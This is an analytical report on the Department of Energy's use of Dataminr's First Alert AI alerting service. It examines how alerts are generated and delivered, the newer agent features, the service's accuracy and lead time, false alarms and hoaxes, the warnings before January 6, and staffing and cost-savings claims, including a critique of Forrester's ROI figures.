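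The first Baltimore alert reported a road closure and gave no sign of a disaster. An emergency officer who set the service to deliver only the most serious messages would have missed it. The problem would be worse at a nuclear site, where the visible signs may have little to do with the danger. A small fire involving plutonium could matter far more than a large grass fire. Dataminr's labels are also unrelated to DOE's emergency classes.

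### Matching the event to users

Customers receive alerts only for events that match what they have asked for. According to the Hawaii briefing, First Alert users choose topics, geographic areas and levels of priority. In his October 2019 article, Jaimes wrote that Dataminr's routing software could also take account of a customer's buildings and traveling employees, and of a phone's location if the user agreed to share it. These factors affected who received an alert, how critical it appeared and how it arrived.

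In one matching method described in the patent application, the system turns a request into a list of alternatives, each of which may combine several conditions. An emergency officer might ask for "fire and near the site, or explosion and near the site". The software multiplies the probabilities of the conditions in each combination and keeps the combination if the product exceeds a threshold. If the probability that a group of posts concerns a fire is 0.9 and the probability that it is near the site is 0.8, the product is 0.72, so the officer receives the alert if the threshold is 0.5. If the officer had also required a hazardous material, and the probability of that was only 0.3, the product would fall to about 0.22 and the officer would not receive the alert.

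Narrow requests can therefore hide an event while its details are still unclear, which is when an early warning would be most valuable. Multiplying probabilities is also valid only if the conditions are independent, and often they aren't. A fire at a chemical plant, for example, makes the presence of hazardous material more likely.

Choosing an alert area involves a similar compromise. In 2024 the Windy Deuce fire came within four miles of Pantex. An area limited to two miles around the plant would have excluded the fire, while one covering the whole Texas Panhandle would have included every other fire burning there that day. DOE has not disclosed which areas or topics its officials have chosen, and these settings could affect the tool's usefulness as much as the quality of Dataminr's models does.

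### Writing and delivering the alert

An alert is usually a sentence with a place, a time and a type of source. In Dataminr's *First Alert in Action* (2024), one alert reports extensive structural damage from a tornado in Little Rock, Arkansas, and gives its source as "Local Source via Social Media". Another, about a pause in Army National Guard flights, cites local news. The source label is useful because an unconfirmed witness report and an official announcement call for different responses.

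In 2019, Dataminr generated the text of its aircraft alerts by turning the detected facts into phrases and joining them into a sentence. The company says that in 2022 it began using its own generative language models to describe events. Sentences generated this way can read more smoothly than those built from set phrases, but they can also include details that were not in the original material, an error researchers call hallucination. Jaimes listed hallucination among the difficulties of language models in his 2023 talk.

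People also helped create alerts, at least in 2019. Wilcox wrote that AI models and a team of subject experts produced them together, and that the experts' work fed back into the models. Dataminr emphasizes automation on its recent product pages and doesn't explain there whether a person checks any alerts before they go out. A human check could matter for a warning about a nuclear site, since an experienced editor might recognize that a photograph came from an earlier fire.

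Customers can receive alerts through a website, a mobile app, email or an application programming interface (API), which passes data directly between computer systems. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards $318M contract for Dataminr alerting services technology* reported that the Air Force asked for all four in its 2026 solicitation. With an ordinary account, somebody has to notice the alert and pass it on, while the API can send nine fields of data straight to an operations center's own display. Dataminr told government users in June 2026 that First Alert was once available only through individual accounts and that people had to pass important alerts along by hand.

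This difference matters to DOE because its sites have had trouble sharing information during emergencies. An alert on one officer's phone would do little to fix that, but a feed into a display that headquarters and the site both watch might help. A shared display could also spread an error to everyone at once. According to Esri's guide, customers can remove or rename fields in the First Alert feed but can't add new ones. A site that wanted to mark an alert as "confirmed by phone" would have to do so in a separate step after the data arrived.

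In the example, the emergency center might receive this alert at 2:06 p.m., "Smoke visible near Route 9 and Mill Road, north of the site: Local Source Photo via Social Media." The officer on duty still has to call the site to find out what is burning.

### From alerts to First Alert Advanced

The process described so far is Dataminr's older alerting function. Since 2024, the company has added software that keeps working on an event after the first alert.

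| Addition | When First Alert customers could get it | What it might add to the smoke example |
|---|---|---|
| Live briefs (ReGenAI) | 2024 | A summary that changes when someone reports that the fire has crossed Mill Road |
| Intel Agents for physical events | Limited trial by October 2025; general release expected that November | Background on earlier fires in the area and on nearby communities |
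| Automated corroboration | August 2026 | A matching notice from the county fire department |
| Briefs tailored to the customer | August 2026 | An explanation of how the fire could affect the site's gates and staff |
| Predictions | August 2026 | A forecast of road closures or further spread |

By the 2024 Hawaii briefing, First Alert already included ReGenAI, Dataminr's name for summaries that are automatically rewritten as new information arrives. Its summary of the Baltimore accident began with a ship striking the bridge and later included the ship's name and the missing workers. Someone who joins late can read one current paragraph instead of piecing together a series of alerts. But a rewritten paragraph can conceal what changed, so an emergency center would need to keep the earlier versions to check later what officials knew at a given time.

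Intel Agents are AI programs that search for information on their own. According to Security Informed (2025), a trade publication that carried Dataminr's announcement, they generate and answer hundreds of questions about each event. They search the incoming data, an archive of more than 12 years of past events and the wider internet, and they decide where to look and which results are relevant. In the announcement's example of a wildfire, the agents would report the projected spread and the communities most at risk.

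Dataminr says more than 60 specialized language models support its platform. The company launched First Alert Advanced on August 26, 2026, according to Intelligence Community News' *Dataminr launches First Alert Advanced*. Dataminr's *Autonomous Real-Time Intelligence* describes a package of four functions: corroboration by agents, context from agents, tailored live briefs, and what the company calls "tactical predictive intelligence". The package also includes an agent that helps users set up watchlists and custom alerts on very local or specific subjects. Custom alerts could help a DOE site follow a single access road.

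Corroboration addresses a weakness of the older service, which could send an alert citing only one local source. In the smoke example, a notice from the county fire department would be much stronger evidence than a fourth anonymous post. But the agents search public information, and a local newspaper or county office may have repeated the original post. Agreement between sources adds evidence only if they learned of the event independently, and it is unclear how well Dataminr's agents check for this.

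Predictions deserve more caution. The software compares a new event with patterns in Dataminr's archive and projects how it may develop over the next few hours. Ted Bailey, the company's founder and chief executive, said in Breaking Defense's *Dataminr AI tech to go live on NATO Maven system* that after the first US and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026, the system had predicted disruption in the Strait of Hormuz, sharply higher oil prices and the deaths of senior leaders. The seller chose these successes, and Bailey didn't say how many other predictions the system made or how many failed. Many analysts would also have expected oil prices to rise. The archive may contain thousands of useful precedents for a grass fire but will contain very few for an accident with nuclear material, where responders would do better to rely on the site's own measurements and release models.

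### Which parts DOE has confirmed

DOE has confirmed only a small part of this process. FedScoop reported that DOE's inventory entry mentions natural language processing and incident information. Both match Dataminr's older alerting function. The entry doesn't rule out alerts based on photographs, audio or sensor data, because Dataminr could analyze those before sending DOE a line of text.

DOE first deployed the tool in January 2025, when First Alert already included ReGenAI, so officials may have had live briefs from the start. They could not have had Intel Agents for physical events then, because those were still in a limited trial nine months later. First Alert Advanced came out about seven months after DOE published its inventory, so the inventory entry can't describe it.

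DOE may have added some of these functions since, but nothing public shows that it has. The launch announcement names the Departments of Homeland Security, State and Justice among First Alert's users and does not mention DOE, though the list is only a selection. Dataminr's *Receive AI-Powered Real-Time Alerts for Emergency Management* now advertises Intel Agents to emergency managers alongside the company's ordinary alerts, so an existing customer could plausibly move from one to the other by changing its subscription. If DOE did so, its officials would receive AI-generated accounts of what an event means and what may happen next, instead of reports of what people have posted.

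## How early and how reliable are the alerts?

DOE has not published any measurement of how early its Dataminr alerts arrive or how often they are right. The usual measures are precision, recall and lead time:

precision = correct alerts / all alerts

recall = real events that produced an alert / all real events

lead time = arrival of the user's next best source − arrival of the alert

If a site receives 50 alerts in a year and 40 of them correctly report separate events, precision is 80 percent. If 60 events happened nearby that year, recall is 67 percent. Lead time varies from event to event, and it is negative when the alert arrives after a phone call with the same news.

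Improving one measure often worsens another. If a service waited for a fire department to confirm each report, it would gain precision but lose much of its lead time.

Recall is the hardest to measure because it requires a list of the events the service missed. DOE has part of that list, since sites must report their emergencies to headquarters. Staff could check whether an alert came before each report, and by how long. The sample would be small, though. If the service caught 19 of 20 emergencies, the measured recall would be 95 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 75 percent.

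### Minutes ahead of the news

On January 29, 2025, a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River near Washington. Dataminr quotes an unnamed military watch center as saying it got its first indications of the accident from the service, "at least 20-30 minutes ahead of the local news cycle". Ted Bailey, Dataminr's chief executive, told Breaking Defense that the system detected the first of the 2026 US and Israeli strikes on Iran 15 minutes before any mainstream coverage. He put the alert at 1:12 a.m. on February 28, three minutes before the time US Central Command later gave for the start of the operation.

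Both claims are plausible, because people near a loud event often post about it before a newsroom can confirm it. But neither includes the alert's text or the time of the first news report, so outsiders can't check them. The Iran timing is also puzzling, because an alert can't report a strike that hasn't happened. Either the official start time is approximate or the alert described something that came before the strikes.

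Even if both claims are accurate, they describe selected successes, like the predictions Bailey cited. Dataminr sends 400,000 alerts a day, so some would arrive very early even if the typical alert arrived late.

Local news is also the wrong comparison for an emergency center. Air traffic controllers did not need television to learn of the Potomac collision, and a DOE site hears from its own staff, county dispatchers and neighboring fire departments. In the fictional hillside fire, Dataminr's alert arrived at 2:06 p.m. Suppose the other sources arrived at these times:

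| Who needs to know | Next best source | Arrival | Lead time of the 2:06 alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local television viewers | First news report | 2:35 | 29 minutes |
| DOE headquarters | Phone call from the site | 2:30 | 24 minutes |
| The site | Phone call from the county dispatcher | 2:04 | −2 minutes |

This alert could be useful to a customer at headquarters but useless to one at the site. No public information shows which kind of customer DOE mostly is.

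Lead time also depends on when you start measuring. Emails from the D.C. Metropolitan Police Department (2020) include a First Alert message from December 19, 2020 about a man found dead in a parked car on Vine Street in Washington. It arrived at 6:21 p.m., three minutes after the Twitter post it relied on. But according to the post, an officer had found the victims around 1:30 p.m., nearly five hours before the alert.

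The alert also gave the wrong city. A police lieutenant told Dataminr that the event was definitely not in Washington and had probably happened in Baltimore, and called it "another bad geocoded event". A Dataminr employee replied that the software had apparently relied on the location in the poster's profile, which listed Washington. The profile also mentioned Baltimore. One complaint from 2020 isn't enough to estimate the error rate of today's service, although "another" implies that the lieutenant had seen the problem before. The complaint does show that a service can process posts quickly and still send alerts that are out of date and give the wrong location.

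For more than a decade, researchers have had a better way to score speed. *Processing Social Media Messages in Mass Emergency* (2014) describes an evaluation that used modified versions of precision and recall, with penalties for late and repeated information. The evaluation tested every team's system on the same events, so no team could report only its best cases. Dataminr has not published results of this kind for First Alert.

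### What independent studies have measured

Nobody outside Dataminr appears to have published a test of First Alert's precision, recall or lead time. The closest evidence comes from research systems that do related work.

CrisisFACTS, a shared evaluation for research teams, tests how well software summarizes a disaster from public posts and news. *DQNC2S* (2024) describes the 2022 edition, which covered four wildfires, three hurricanes and a flood. For each disaster, teams received a stream of time-stamped texts and about 50 questions that responders might ask. Their software had to produce a daily timeline of the most important developments. The stream for the 2019 Saddleridge wildfire in California contained 34,480 texts from four days.

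Scores in the 2023 edition, which covered ten disasters, were low. According to *Multi-Query Focused Disaster Summarization via Instruction-Based Prompting* (2024), the submitted systems recovered an average of 7.8 percent of the facts that evaluators looked for. The paper's own system, which used a language model, recovered 16 percent, ranging from about 10 percent to 20 percent across disasters. A short summary can't contain every fact, and language models have improved greatly since then.

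These scores are also weak evidence about detection, because the software started with the information that a disaster was under way. They are more relevant to Dataminr's live briefs. An official who reads only a brief may miss information that responders have posted.

*Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) comes closer to detection. For a known disaster or attack, it uses a language model to check whether a news article discusses a recent event of that type in that place. Rewording the prompt changed precision and recall by no more than one percentage point, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on exact wording. But the researchers could score only events with at least one article about them, so events that nobody covered, which matter most for a remote site, could not count as misses.

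Language models can also misread what people mean. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) tested small, inexpensive models on comments about Bangladesh's July uprising. One model labeled the sentiment correctly 76 percent of the time, and models often missed sarcasm. Classifying sentiment is a different task from detecting events, and the strongest current models are far more capable than the ones tested. But an alerting service faces similar ambiguity when, for example, someone posts that a team is "on fire," meaning that it is playing well.

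*CrisisLTLSum*, a 2022 study four of whose six authors worked for Dataminr, found that models did much worse than people at following local crises. It covered wildfires, local fires, traffic and storms, which are closer in size to most DOE incidents, but it tested research models, not First Alert, on Twitter posts.

Two recent reports on AI for emergency managers do not fill the gap. In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a report for RAND, a nonprofit research organization, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) identified 1,179 products from 717 companies. They collected the information between October 2025 and March 2026, almost entirely from public sources. They name Dataminr Pulse, the company's product for businesses, as an example of a tool that scans social media and news for emerging events. They did not rank or evaluate any product, so the mention is not evidence that Pulse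 works.

The RAND researchers say emergency managers choose among many products with little standardized information on performance. They also list as an open research question whether large language models can effectively support emergency management. They recommend an independent clearinghouse, similar to *Consumer Reports*, to evaluate products, and see low-risk pilots with clear criteria for success as a way to test vendors' claims. DOE could run such a pilot with its own incident records.

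The other report, *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025), examines how emergency managers could combine data from many systems for use by AI. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a DOE laboratory, produced it for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Officials at the laboratory's workshops and exercises had complained of poor situational awareness, which supports the case for better information. But the report excludes applications, and therefore alerting services. It does describe supporting technologies, including methods for recording where information came from, which could help an officer recognize that five alerts are based on one photograph.

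### Why rare emergencies produce false alarms

Even accurate software produces mostly false alarms when the events it looks for are rare. Suppose it examines 10,000 candidate events near a site, such as clusters of posts about smoke, and only one is a real emergency. The software catches 95 percent of real emergencies and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other candidates. On average it will produce 0.95 correct alerts and 99.99 false ones:

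precision = 0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.009

Fewer than 1 in 100 alerts are real, even though the software judges about 99 percent of the candidates correctly. The result depends heavily on the false alarm rate:

| False alarm rate | Expected false alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Alerts to check for each real emergency caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% | 106 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% | 12 |
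| 0.01% | 1 | 49% | 2 |

If an officer needs five minutes to check an alert by phone, finding one real emergency takes almost nine hours of calls in the first row and about ten minutes in the last. Better recall would hardly help. Even if the software caught every real emergency, only 1 percent of its alerts in the first row would be real if the false alarm rate stayed at 1 percent.

These numbers are invented, and the real ones depend partly on which events DOE wants to know about. If officials cared about every brush fire and road closure, 100 of the 10,000 candidates might be relevant instead of one. With the same 1 percent false alarm rate, about 49 percent of the software's alerts would then be correct. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the target events were in the test.

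Requiring stronger evidence before sending an alert should mean fewer false alerts, but the software will also miss more real events. Suppose it waits for three witnesses to post, and people decide independently whether to post. A city fire that attracts an average of 20 posts will almost always trigger an alert, but a ranchland fire that attracts an average of one will do so only about 8 percent of the time. Even if one post were enough, the software would miss 37 percent of these rural fires because nobody would post about them.

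Remote DOE sites may therefore need a lower threshold than city offices, and more phone calls to sort out the false alarms. A severe event can also knock out power or cell towers, which keeps witnesses from reporting it. Jensen and colleagues found that most of the products they surveyed stop working when connectivity fails, so the user's connection is a weak point too.

Dataminr may also weigh missed events against false alarms differently from DOE. The Intercept (2020), citing unnamed sources, reported that the priority in alerts for police was to find as much danger as possible, "real or perceived". The sources were discussing alerts about possible gang members, and Dataminr replied that First Alert does not identify signs of gang association or determine whether an event is a crime. The account is old and concerns a different use, but any alerting company would plausibly have the same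 incentive, because customers are more likely to cancel over a missed disaster than over an unnecessary alert.

### Hoaxes, exercises and AI-generated images

In December 2025, after a magnitude 3.3 earthquake, social media users shared a suspected AI-generated photograph that appeared to show serious damage to a bridge in Lancaster, in northwest England. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). The hoax delayed 32 passenger and freight services.

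Network Rail was right to act on the image, since a train on a broken bridge would have been far worse than a delay. The British rail minister told Parliament that Network Rail had treated the image like a call from a member of the public (Hendy, 2025, *Railways*). Under its procedures, staff slow or stop trains and inspect the site while colleagues check drivers' reports, security cameras and structural sensors.

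Automated corroboration would probably have been less useful than those checks. Dataminr's agents search public information for supporting evidence. They would quickly have confirmed that the earthquake was real, which would have made the photograph more believable. They would have found no official report of damage, but such reports take time even when damage is real. Early on, the software could at best have labeled the image unconfirmed, because the evidence that could settle the matter was at the bridge or in Network Rail's own systems.

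Fakes often follow a real disaster. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined a video of a bridge in Nepal collapsing into floodwater and found that AI had generated it. The flood itself happened on August 26, 2026, and the video was circulating within two days. The clip had visible glitches, and an online detection tool rated it 100 percent likely to be AI-generated. Automatic detectors could catch some fakes this way, but a detector that works on video may not work on a one-sentence report of smoke. *CrisisFake* (2026) examines whether the benchmarks used to test detectors of AI-written disaster posts are valid.

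Agreement between news outlets is not a complete safeguard either. The British fact-checking organization Full Fact reported in *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets* that several outlets, including The Times, had published images that AI had probably created or edited. The outlets removed the images after Full Fact contacted them. Until then, software searching for corroboration could have found the same false images in several respected publications.

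In the base-rate example, with a 1 percent false alarm rate, the chance that a single alert reflects a real emergency is below 1 percent. If a second, equally accurate and fully independent source agrees, the chance rises to about 47 percent. If the second source merely copied the first, the chance does not change. Requiring two independent sources also lowers the share of real emergencies that pass from 95 to about 90 percent.

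Dataminr quotes a senior detective at an unnamed state agency who says Intel Agents "help with verifying the validity of the incident", but the company gives no error rate for the agents. Dataminr's own *The Buyer’s Guide to Autonomous Real-Time Intelligence Platforms* advises government buyers to compare products on corroboration and hallucination risk. DOE could reasonably ask for test results on both.

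Training at DOE sites is another source of false alarms. In July 2026, police in Waco, Texas, warned residents about AI-generated crime alerts after one reported a training exercise as an officer shooting (Leh, 2026, *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts*). The following month, police in Massachusetts warned against relying on AI apps that interpret scanner traffic, after false reports caused confusion (Hoffman, 2026, *Local police chiefs weigh in on pitfalls, benefits of AI scanner apps*).

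Neither story concerns Dataminr, but the company also processes audio from radio scanners. If software picked up radio traffic from an exercise like the one at Pantex in 2024 without the words "this is a drill", it could report a disaster at a nuclear weapons plant. Looking for corroboration might make this worse, because other people could hear the same traffic and post about it. Sharing a calendar of exercises with the officers who receive the alerts would be a simple precaution.

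An alert about a real event can also give officials wrong details. Talia Jane, a journalist whose protest coverage appeared in Dataminr alerts to Los Angeles police, told The Intercept (2025) that the company's summaries of her posts were sometimes inaccurate.

### The warnings before January 6

Dataminr warned US Capitol security officers before the attack of January 6, 2021, with no apparent effect. *Internal emails reveal Capitol security officials dismissed warnings*, a CNN story on the website of the Oregon television station KTVZ, reports that a Dataminr representative told the officers on the morning of January 5 that First Alert had detected several troubling posts. One urged people to help storm the Capitol and threatened to kill police officers and federal employees. About three hours later, the representative reported similar talk on the social media platform Parler.

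The second message reached Valerie Hasberry, the chief security officer for the Architect of the Capitol, whose office maintains the buildings. Hasberry asked the security command center for any updates on credible threats. An officer there consulted a supervisor and replied that there was no talk of credible threats or of storming the Capitol. Officials still held that view after reviewing the posts.

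The service's record before January 5 was mixed. On December 19, the D.C. police lieutenant who complained about the Vine Street alert also told Dataminr that officers had manually found talk of a large January 6 protest before First Alert did. The employee replied that Dataminr's agreements with social media companies and its contract with the city did not allow alerts about the planning or scheduling of protests, but that it could send alerts about related dangers to public safety. A user who doesn't know about these limits may assume from a lack of alerts that nothing is happening.

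The FBI's contract with Dataminr ended on December 31, 2020, less than a week before the January 6 attack, and a competitor, ZeroFox, took over on January 1. In emails published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2023), staff at the FBI's Washington office called the change "most untimely" because much of their crisis response depended on Dataminr. On January 2, they had ZeroFox accounts but no automated searches. The FBI assigned more analysts and searched by hand, which a senior official at the office described as more laborious.

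More alerts alone would probably not have prevented the failure. *Capitol Attack* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that all ten agencies it reviewed had identified potential threats of violence. But some did not fully process or share the information. The Capitol Police, for example, did not pass its threat assessments to its frontline officers.

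The warnings were harder for officials to judge at the time than they are for readers now. Erik Dahl, a scholar of intelligence failures, says in Just Security's *FBI, DHS Failed to Take Jan. 6 Threats Seriously, Senate Report Says* that the "sheer volume of warnings" was surprising. Agencies dismissed many as hyperbole, and most violent posts are never followed by violence. But warnings from many separate sources about the same place and date deserve more weight than any one of them would alone.

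DOE says it uses Dataminr to learn of incidents, which are usually easier to verify than threats. An officer can call a site to ask whether a building is on fire, but can't establish by phone whether a stranger's written threat is serious. DOE would still need rules for who checks an alert, how quickly, and who must be told if the check is inconclusive.

### Trusting alerts too much or too little

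People who work with automated warnings make two opposite mistakes. One is automation bias, which is accepting a system's output without looking for evidence against it. The other is alert fatigue, which is responding slowly or not at all after too many false or trivial alerts.

After a run of false alarms, DOE officers could overcorrect by limiting First Alert to its most serious category. The DHS intelligence office overcorrected in a similar way after the protests of summer 2020. During the protests, its leaders pushed staff to report anything related to violence, and staff reported even unlikely threats from single sources, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. After criticism of those reports, new leaders encouraged staff to report only threats they were confident were real. On January 3, 2021, one employee told a colleague that there were threats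 but "our threshold is just very high now". These were human analysts reacting to criticism, so the case isn't a test of automated alerts.

Automation bias can persist even after someone has caught the mistake. In October 2025, an AI gun detection system at a Baltimore County high school flagged a student holding a bag of Doritos. Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police* recounts that school officials reviewed the footage and canceled the alert within about two minutes. Police came anyway, and four students have alleged in a lawsuit that at least six patrol cars arrived and that some officers had drawn their guns. The state's inspector general for education found a failure in how the school delegated authority and found that the principal had apparently never been trained on the system.

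A false alert about a DOE site could likewise reach headquarters, the site and local police at the same time, but a correction might reach only one of them. Each recipient would need to know who is authorized to cancel an alert and how the cancellation will arrive.

Officers can also rely too much on the absence of alerts. If a service has been right for months, someone at headquarters may stop calling a site during a storm because no alert has arrived. But at a remote site, there may be no alert because nobody was close enough to post about a problem.

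## Does the system replace staff, and what does it save?

DOE has not said that anyone lost a job because of the Dataminr tool, and it has given no dollar figure for savings. In its inventory entry, DOE compares the tool with a large team that "would be required", which suggests that it never had such a team.

### "In place of a large team"

DOE's sentence could mean that the tool replaced emergency staff, that DOE avoided hiring more people to watch for incidents, or that DOE avoided building its own software. The words "would be" make replacement the least likely reading.

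"Coding and development" more naturally means programming, so the best reading is that DOE avoided software work. Avoided hiring is also possible, since "emergency services facilitation" could include watching for incidents, and "coding" can mean labeling reports by type. OMB's inventory form asks agencies whether a project includes custom-developed code, and DOE's answer could help settle this. A "no" would suggest that DOE bought a finished product.

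Georgetown professor Stephen Weymouth told FedScoop that the tool appears to substitute for "federal employees building and staffing a comparable in-house system". He also said that such a system is meant to augment human expertise, "not necessarily replace it". Both can be true, because the tool could save DOE from needing a team of programmers and still leave its duty officers with as much work as before, or more if they have to check many false alarms.

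Comparing Dataminr with a large in-house team also makes the tool's savings look large. The Air Force received eight offers when it sought an alerting service in 2026, according to DefenseScoop, so DOE's realistic alternative was probably another company's subscription. Dataminr might save little or nothing compared with that.

DOE could save more by avoiding hiring, but only if it would otherwise have added a desk staffed around the clock. Staffing that desk would take 8,760 hours a year, or about five people if each works 1,800 hours after leave and holidays. At $50 an hour, it would cost $438,000 a year. DOE headquarters already has its Watch Center, and someone there would still have to read Dataminr's alerts and call the sites.

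### Staffing at DOE and NNSA

NNSA has lost many federal employees since DOE deployed the tool. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in October 2026, reports that the agency's federal workforce peaked at 1,991 early in fiscal year 2025, which began in October 2024. By the second quarter of fiscal 2026 it had fallen by 11.9 percent, to 1,755. GAO had reported roughly 1,800 in May 2024. Newhouse (2026) wrote in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* that NNSA had "more than lost its recent hiring gains".

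GAO attributes the decline in staff mainly to very limited hiring and to departures, mostly by employees who chose to retire or resign. It does not list AI as a main reason. NNSA limited its hiring in response to presidential directives in early 2025. That year, a spokesperson called the staff reductions "manageable" and said the agency was still filling some mission-critical jobs, according to USA TODAY's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries*.

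Neither the firings nor the furloughs at NNSA in 2025 are evidence that the tool replaced anyone. In February, the administration fired NNSA employees en masse and then brought staff back, as The Daily Climate's *Trump administration reinstates nuclear agency staff after mass firings* recounts. NNSA furloughed employees in October, during the 43-day government shutdown, because funding had lapsed, and furloughed employees keep their jobs.

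The losses across DOE were proportionally larger. *DOE's 2025 in Review* (Kizer, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3,050 employees, or 19.6 percent of the federal staff, left through the government's deferred resignation program. Its chart gives the same number for the department's total staff decline between September 2024 and September 2025, so the figure may include people who left in other ways.

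DOE's cleanup office had a 45 percent vacancy rate at the end of fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026), up from the 17 percent GAO reported in 2024. The office had 856 federal employees left, according to E&E News' *Congressional watchdog raises alarm over staff shortage at DOE nuclear waste cleanup*. With a 45 percent vacancy rate, that implies about 700 empty positions. Shortages across the department persisted in July 2026, judging by the title of the Federation of American Scientists' *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities* (2026).

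None of these figures separates out the offices that handle emergencies, so they don't show whether NNSA's Office of Emergency Management shrank, grew or stayed the same size. They also exclude contractors, who number about 70,000 at NNSA and include many of the people who handle emergencies at the sites.

DOE probably did not buy the tool to cover for the departures, because it deployed the tool in January 2025, when NNSA had just spent a year expanding its workforce. GAO had found that NNSA was already struggling to recruit and keep staff before then, so a shortage of applicants could have made an outside service attractive, though DOE has not said so. The later losses may have made the tool more important to the remaining staff. They may also have influenced how DOE described it in the inventory, which was due in December 2025, after most of the departures.

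Two bills introduced in December 2025 aim to produce better evidence about AI and jobs. FedScoop reported that the bipartisan AI Workforce Prepare Act would lay the groundwork for modernized labor market data on AI, while the Workforce of the Future Act, from three Senate Democrats, would start related research. Both were still proposals in early 2026, and either will lapse if it is not law when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Even if both passed, national labor data would be unlikely to show how one alerting tool affected jobs in one department's emergency offices. OMB could get more relevant evidence by adding a question about avoided or eliminated positions to its inventory form, which has no such question.

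### How Forrester calculated a 414 percent return

DOE has publicized savings from other software. Nextgov's *Energy expects $74M in annual savings from new AI and data tools* (2026) describes Quanta, a tool DOE created with the company Databricks. Quanta helped the Office of Electricity reduce 200 gigabytes of documents to four gigabytes in 12 minutes. This result doesn't show how much an alerting service saves.

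The most detailed estimate for First Alert is the 2025 study that Dataminr commissioned from Forrester. The consultants interviewed six users and combined their experiences into a "composite", an imaginary regional public agency with a 15-person operations center. Over three years, the composite gains $1.4 million in benefits and $1.2 million in net value, for a return on investment of 414 percent. The cost follows from the definition of the return:

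return = (benefits − cost) / cost

cost = benefits / (1 + return) = $1.4 million / 5.14 ≈ $272,000

Forrester's unrounded cost figure is $279,951, of which $273,347 is fees to Dataminr and the rest is for training and vendor management. All these totals are present values, meaning Forrester discounted money in later years by 10 percent a year.

| Benefit to the composite | Value over three years | Share of total |
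|---|---|---|
| Less time reviewing irrelevant information | $1,011,077 | 70.3% |
| Less time searching public sources | $190,887 | 13.3% |
| Less time training new analysts | $116,832 | 8.1% |
| Less time preparing situation reports | $98,966 | 6.9% |
| Faster response to critical events | $21,488 | 1.5% |

Saved staff time, nearly all of it analysts' time, makes up 98.5 percent of the benefits in the study. Faster response, the benefit closest to DOE's stated purpose, adds almost nothing to the total. The study puts no dollar value on lives saved or accidents prevented, so it could greatly understate the value of one early warning in a disaster.

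The largest benefit depends on a few assumptions. In the first year, analysts would have reviewed 150,000 pieces of possibly relevant information at seven minutes each. First Alert removes 90 percent of them, which frees 15,750 hours. Forrester values an hour at $50 but counts only half of the freed time, because employees don't spend all of it on useful work. That gives $393,750, which Forrester then reduces by 10 percent for uncertainty.

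The hours aren't realistic, even though these discounts look cautious. Reviewing 150,000 signals would take 17,500 hours, and the study adds 4,800 hours for searching public sources, for a total of 22,300. The composite's ten analysts would have only 20,800 hours between them if they worked 40 hours a week with no days off, and they would need some of that time to write reports.

In practice, analysts would have left many of the signals unread. A safety director in education told Forrester that the office had more information "than we could look at in a full day". For such an office, First Alert mainly lets staff cover more, which is valuable but doesn't save hours they would otherwise have worked. Excluding the largest benefit lowers the return from 414 to 53 percent, so the service would still pay for itself if the remaining time savings were real.

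Forrester's estimate for faster response assumes that 15 signals a year led to a response before First Alert and that only eight alerts do so afterwards. Part of the saving therefore comes from responding to fewer events, even though Forrester also credits the service with finding risks that analysts used to miss. That part is real if the other seven responses were to false alarms, but if they were to real incidents, Forrester is counting missed emergencies as a benefit.

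Saving staff time also doesn't reduce an agency's budget unless the agency cuts positions or leaves them unfilled. The composite does neither, and its team grows from 10 analysts to 12 over the three years. Such an agency would spend more than before because it would pay Dataminr as well as its staff. DOE would also spend more if the tool only made its existing officers more productive.

In the interviews, the education director said they no longer have a person dedicated to scanning public information during major events, but did not say whether that person left or moved to other work. A senior detective justified buying First Alert by arguing that the same job would otherwise take at least two more employees. A law enforcement director handled a 20 to 30 percent increase in workload without adding staff. First Alert therefore plausibly reduces the need to hire, although this relies on managers'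 estimates of what would have happened without it.

Six interviews are a weak basis for predicting DOE's savings. The interviewees worked in education, law enforcement, legal services and defense, and none is identified as working at a nuclear site. Forrester also did not compare similar offices with and without the service. Forrester's composite organization had no automated alerts before it bought First Alert. NNSA already received wildfire warnings from FireGuard and incident reports from its sites, so DOE probably had less searching to eliminate. Still, the composite would break even with about a fifth of the projected benefits, so First Alert could be worth its price even if the study is far too optimistic.

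### What other customers pay

Published prices for Dataminr's service range from tens of thousands of dollars to hundreds of millions. HigherGov's *HC104723C0009* describes a Defense Information Systems Agency contract to buy First Alert for "individual use". The New York City Fire Department bought its licenses through a reseller, according to The City Record's *Dataminr First Alert Licenses* (2026). The Air Force has bought Dataminr's alerts for the whole Defense Department twice, under a 2021 contract also listed by HigherGov and a 2026 contract reported by DefenseScoop.

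| Customer | Published amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Fire Department | $75,399 | Renewal in April 2026, length not given |
| Forrester's composite | $100,000 for 15 users | First year |
| Defense Information Systems Agency | Up to $2.59 million, with $600,000 committed | Up to four years from September 2023 |
| Defense Department | Up to $282 million | Five years from June 2021 |
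| Defense Department | $318 million | August 2026 to June 2031 |

The amounts are hard to compare. The 2026 Pentagon contract averages roughly $65 million a year, but it covers an enterprise license that can expand across the military. The Defense Information Systems Agency's total includes optional years that the agency may never have used. The fire department's notice doesn't include the number of licenses, so it can't be used to calculate a price per user.

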